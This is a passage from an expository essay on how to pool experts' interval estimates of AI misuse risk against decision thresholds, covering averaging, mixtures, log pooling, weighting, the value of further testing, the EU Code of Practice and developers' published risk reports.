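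Averaging is easier to defend for single estimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, explains that when two estimates fall on either side of the truth, their average does better than picking one of them at random, and otherwise it does equally well. The midpoints here are 3% and 50%, which average 26.5%. If testing put the figure at 20%, the average would be off by 6.5 points and the experts by 17 and 30. So 26.5% may be a reasonable compromise, but it is not reasonable to give it a margin of only 6 points either side.

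The envelope, which runs from the lowest bound any expert gives to the highest, contains the true value whenever at least one expert's range does. Kenyeres and colleagues see this as an advantage when experts are precise but wrong. But adding experts can never narrow the envelope, and two people in a panel of 50 may set both its ends. If one expert's range ends at 5% and another's starts at 40%, the envelope also includes the values in between, which both experts rule out.

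A mixture, or linear pool, keeps both peaks and gives a 50% chance that the figure is above the threshold. SaferAI's simulation, which samples one expert at a time, produces a mixture. The Interval Consensus Model estimates one shared interval, so, like averaging, it can produce a range that no expert holds. The drawback of a mixture is that the analyst must assume a distribution for each answer (here an even spread). Reporting only the middle 90% of the mixture, 1.4% to 58%, again hides the gap between the peaks, so it would be better to report the chance of exceeding the threshold.

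### How wide the pooled answer should be

The spread of a mixture has two sources:

variance of the mixture = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

The first term is within-expert uncertainty and the second is between-expert disagreement. For the two experts above, disagreement makes up 97% of the total, and averaging the endpoints of their intervals leaves it out.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges leaves out the disagreement between them, which is sometimes an advantage. Suppose two experts have bell-shaped beliefs with standard deviations of 10 points, centred on 40 and 60. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a curve centred on 50 with the same standard deviation, while averaging their probabilities, which produces a mixture, raises it to about 14. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), a mixture is too wide if each expert's own distribution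 has the right width, but it can suit experts who are overconfident. *Forecasting* cites work showing that averaging quantiles, such as the ends of ranges, can give sharper and better calibrated results than averaging probabilities.

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so a mixture is probably the safer choice for AI misuse. Disagreement between experts widens a mixture, so it offers little protection when overconfident experts agree. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to increase the variance by dropping the forecasts nearest the middle. With a panel of nine, that would discard answers when there are already few, so widening everyone's range by a factor estimated from test questions seems better.

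Analysts can also pool probabilities on the log-odds scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this logarithmic pooling means taking the geometric mean of the odds. If the two experts' probabilities are taken to be their interval midpoints, 3% and 50%, their odds are 0.031 and 1. The geometric mean is 0.176, which gives a pooled probability of 15%. The ordinary average was 26.5%, so the developer would add safeguards under ordinary averaging but not under logarithmic pooling.

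Either answer can be reasonable. Logarithmic pooling suits experts who have separate evidence, because it gives heavy weight to a strong reason for ruling something out, even if only one expert has it. Averaging is safer when nobody knows whose evidence is good. But a developer who picks the method after seeing the answers can pick whichever one leads to the decision they want.

### More weight for narrow ranges

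If all the experts' ranges are honest and their errors are independent, the best weights for an average are proportional to 1 / width². The ranges of 1% to 5% and 40% to 60% have widths of 4 and 20, so the narrow one gets 25 times the weight:

(25 × 3% + 1 × 50%) / 26 ≈ 4.8%

This is far below the threshold, whereas the plain average was above it. The milder formula from the review by Lyon, Wintle and Burgman multiplies each expert's stated confidence by one minus the interval's width as a share of the scale. It gives 24.4% if both experts are equally confident.

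The large weight is hard to justify in this case. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong, and the formula gives most of the influence to the more confident expert without any evidence about which range is wrong. If that expert is overconfident, the panel's answer takes on almost all of that expert's error. Narrow ranges deserve extra weight only where the experts' earlier answers show that their narrow ranges were more accurate, which Cooke's calibration questions are designed to test.

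### Two panels with the same best guesses

Disagreement was the main problem in that example. Width matters in a different way when experts agree. Suppose two panels of three experts assess the same model, and the members of each give best guesses of 8%, 10% and 12%. Their ranges differ:

| | Panel one | Panel two |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 6% to 10%, 8% to 12%, 10% to 14% | 2% to 30%, 1% to 40%, 5% to 35% |
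| Mean best guess | 10% | 10% |
| Mean midpoint | 10% | 18.8% |
| Averaged range | 8% to 12% | 2.7% to 35% |
| Envelope | 6% to 14% | 1% to 40% |
| Mean of the mixture | 10% | 12.9% |
| Chance that the figure is above 20% | 0% | About 13% |

If the ratings were single numbers instead of ranges, the two panels would look identical to the developer. The table below shows what several possible rules would require. Its last two rows use SaferAI's PERT curve and treat the ends of each range as limits.

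| Rule | Panel one | Panel two |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards if the mean reaches 20% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Add safeguards if the average upper end reaches 20% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Add safeguards unless there is at least a 90% chance that the figure is below 20% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Test further if the averaged range includes 20% | No test | Test |

Only the rule based on the mean gives the same result for both panels, whether the developer uses best guesses, midpoints or the mean of the mixture. With midpoints, though, panel two comes close to the threshold. Its ranges stretch much further above the best guesses than below them, so its average midpoint is nearly twice its average best guess. A survey that asked for midpoints and widths but not best guesses would have made this panel look much more worried than it is.

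The third rule is sensitive to the assumed curve. A triangular distribution with the same ends and peaks gives panel two a 28% chance of being above the threshold instead of 13%. Both figures lead to the same decision here, but they would lead to different decisions if the rule required only an 80% chance of being below 20%.

### Whether the mean is enough

Defenders of single numbers can argue that the rule based on the mean is correct. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would entirely prevent unacceptable uplift from causing $100 million of harm. The developer breaks even at the threshold, a 20% chance of unacceptable uplift. Without safeguards, the expected harm is $10 million on panel one's figures and $12.9 million on panel two's. Both are less than $20 million, so the developer should not add the safeguards in either case, however wide the ranges are.

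This is correct for a developer who must decide at once and cares only about expected cost. But the rule uses the mean, which can differ from the best guess. If the safeguards cost $12 million, the threshold would be 12%. Panel two's average best guess of 10% would be below that threshold, but its mean of 12.9% would be above it, so the developer would need the ranges even to apply the simple rule.

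The argument is weaker still if the developer can run more tests first. To keep the mean at 10%, suppose a thorough test would move the estimate to 5% with a probability of 80% and to 30% with a probability of 20%. Without the test, the developer adds no safeguards and expects $10 million of harm. With it, the developer adds safeguards only if the estimate rises to 30%:

0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $8 million

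The test is therefore worth up to $2 million. For panel one it is worth nothing for this decision, because no expert thinks the estimate could end up above 14%. The two cases have the same mean, but the developer should pay for testing in only one. More generally, Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that a risk model can show where further evaluation would have the greatest impact.

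A range that crosses the threshold is only a rough sign that testing is worthwhile. If an expert gives a range of 2% to 21%, a test would seldom change the decision, and when it did, the benefit would be small. The test's value also depends on the developer waiting for the result. If the developer releases the model first and attackers copy it, a finding of 30% comes too late. Where temporary safeguards impose little burden, the developer could keep them in place during the test and remove them if the estimate fell to 5%.

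### Delay, alarm and gaming

Wide ranges also let people quote a panel accurately while choosing the number that supports their position. A company that wants to release the model could cite panel two's average lower end of 2.7% and call the evidence of danger too weak to act on, while a campaigner could cite the highest upper end and warn of a 40% chance.

The developer can avoid much of this argument by deciding before the survey who has the burden of proof. Murray and colleagues write that their models could, for example, let analysts be "90% confident" that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. If a regulator had to be 90% sure that the 20% threshold was exceeded before it could demand safeguards, panel two's 13% would be far too low. If the developer instead had to be 90% sure of staying below the threshold, panel two's 87% would fall slightly short. The same answers would therefore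 not justify safeguards under the first standard but would under the second, and better pooling can't settle which standard is right.

A more serious worry is that the rules can be gamed. Under the rule based on the average upper end, one member of panel one could force the developer to add safeguards by raising their upper end from 14% to 38%. Under a rule based on the envelope, raising it to 20% would be enough. A developer could game the rules in the other direction by recruiting experts known for narrow ranges.

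Single numbers don't prevent this either, because the same expert could raise panel one's mean to 20% by moving a best guess from 12% to 42%. Medians are harder to manipulate, since no single member of panel one could push the median upper end above 14%. The research organisation GovAI pooled answers this way in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, where a chart shows the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside the reviewers' median answer for each. However, using a median also means ignoring a lone expert who is worried for a good reason. A developer could add a second trigger for that case, as Anthropic did when it counted how many biology specialists gave the top grade.

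### What the EU code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the Code must estimate both the probability and the severity of each serious risk. They may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, a probability distribution, or numerical ranges for both probability and damage in euros. The Code therefore allows interval ratings but does not require them, and a company may instead give a single word without indicating how sure it is.

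Uncertainty gets more attention when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. For this decision, they must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and then apply a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of risk, including later improvements in capability; about the assessment itself, including tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability; and about the safeguards, which attackers may get round. Companies must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

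The Code gives no formula for the margin, and the choice of formula determines whether the width of the experts' intervals affects the result. With a fixed margin of 5 points, the developer in the example would act at 15% instead of 20%, and both panels would still be below the threshold. If the developer added half of the average width to the mean best guess, panel one would come to 12% and panel two to about 26%, so only panel two would exceed the 20% threshold. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor, which gives a developer good reason to enlarge the margin for a panel whose 80% ranges have contained the truth only 60% of the time.

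Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. This resembles the rule of gathering more evidence, except that the company must protect people in the meantime. The Code imposes no such duty when a company's best estimate is acceptable but its range extends into unacceptable risk, unless the safety margin covers that case.

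Companies must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The Code mentions time ranges and probability distributions for these forecasts, and companies must explain the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

None of this specifies how a company should combine estimates from experts who disagree. The Code requires at least "state-of-the-art" methods for estimating risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define that term for risk modelling and that specialists haven't agreed on which methods qualify. They find similar gaps in California's SB 53 and in the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

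### What developers publish

An interval can cross a threshold only if the threshold is a number. Murray and colleagues give an example from aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers' thresholds are mostly much vaguer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

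The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. The policy has no figure for how much help is significant, but its threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, whether Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it relies on the strength of the argument for safety.

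Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to cover the evidence about the models, the safeguards, the remaining risk from each threat and the overall level of risk, but it doesn't have to give a probability or a range. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment in one model as "very low, but higher than" for its predecessors.

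Anthropic raised that rating to "low", and uncertainty was the deciding factor. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument in the August report still supported "very low". Mowshowitz disputed several steps of that argument but thought raising the rating was right, because even someone who accepted every step should allow for the chance that the whole model was wrong.

Anthropic's verbal rating thus worked roughly like a numerical rule based on the upper end of a range. However, outsiders can't tell from "low" how wide the company's range had become, or how much wider it would have to get before the rating rose again. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it held its judgement about novel biological weapons "with some uncertainty", and that it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Without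 a range and a numerical threshold, readers can't tell whether less uncertainty would have led to weaker safeguards, or more uncertainty to stronger ones.
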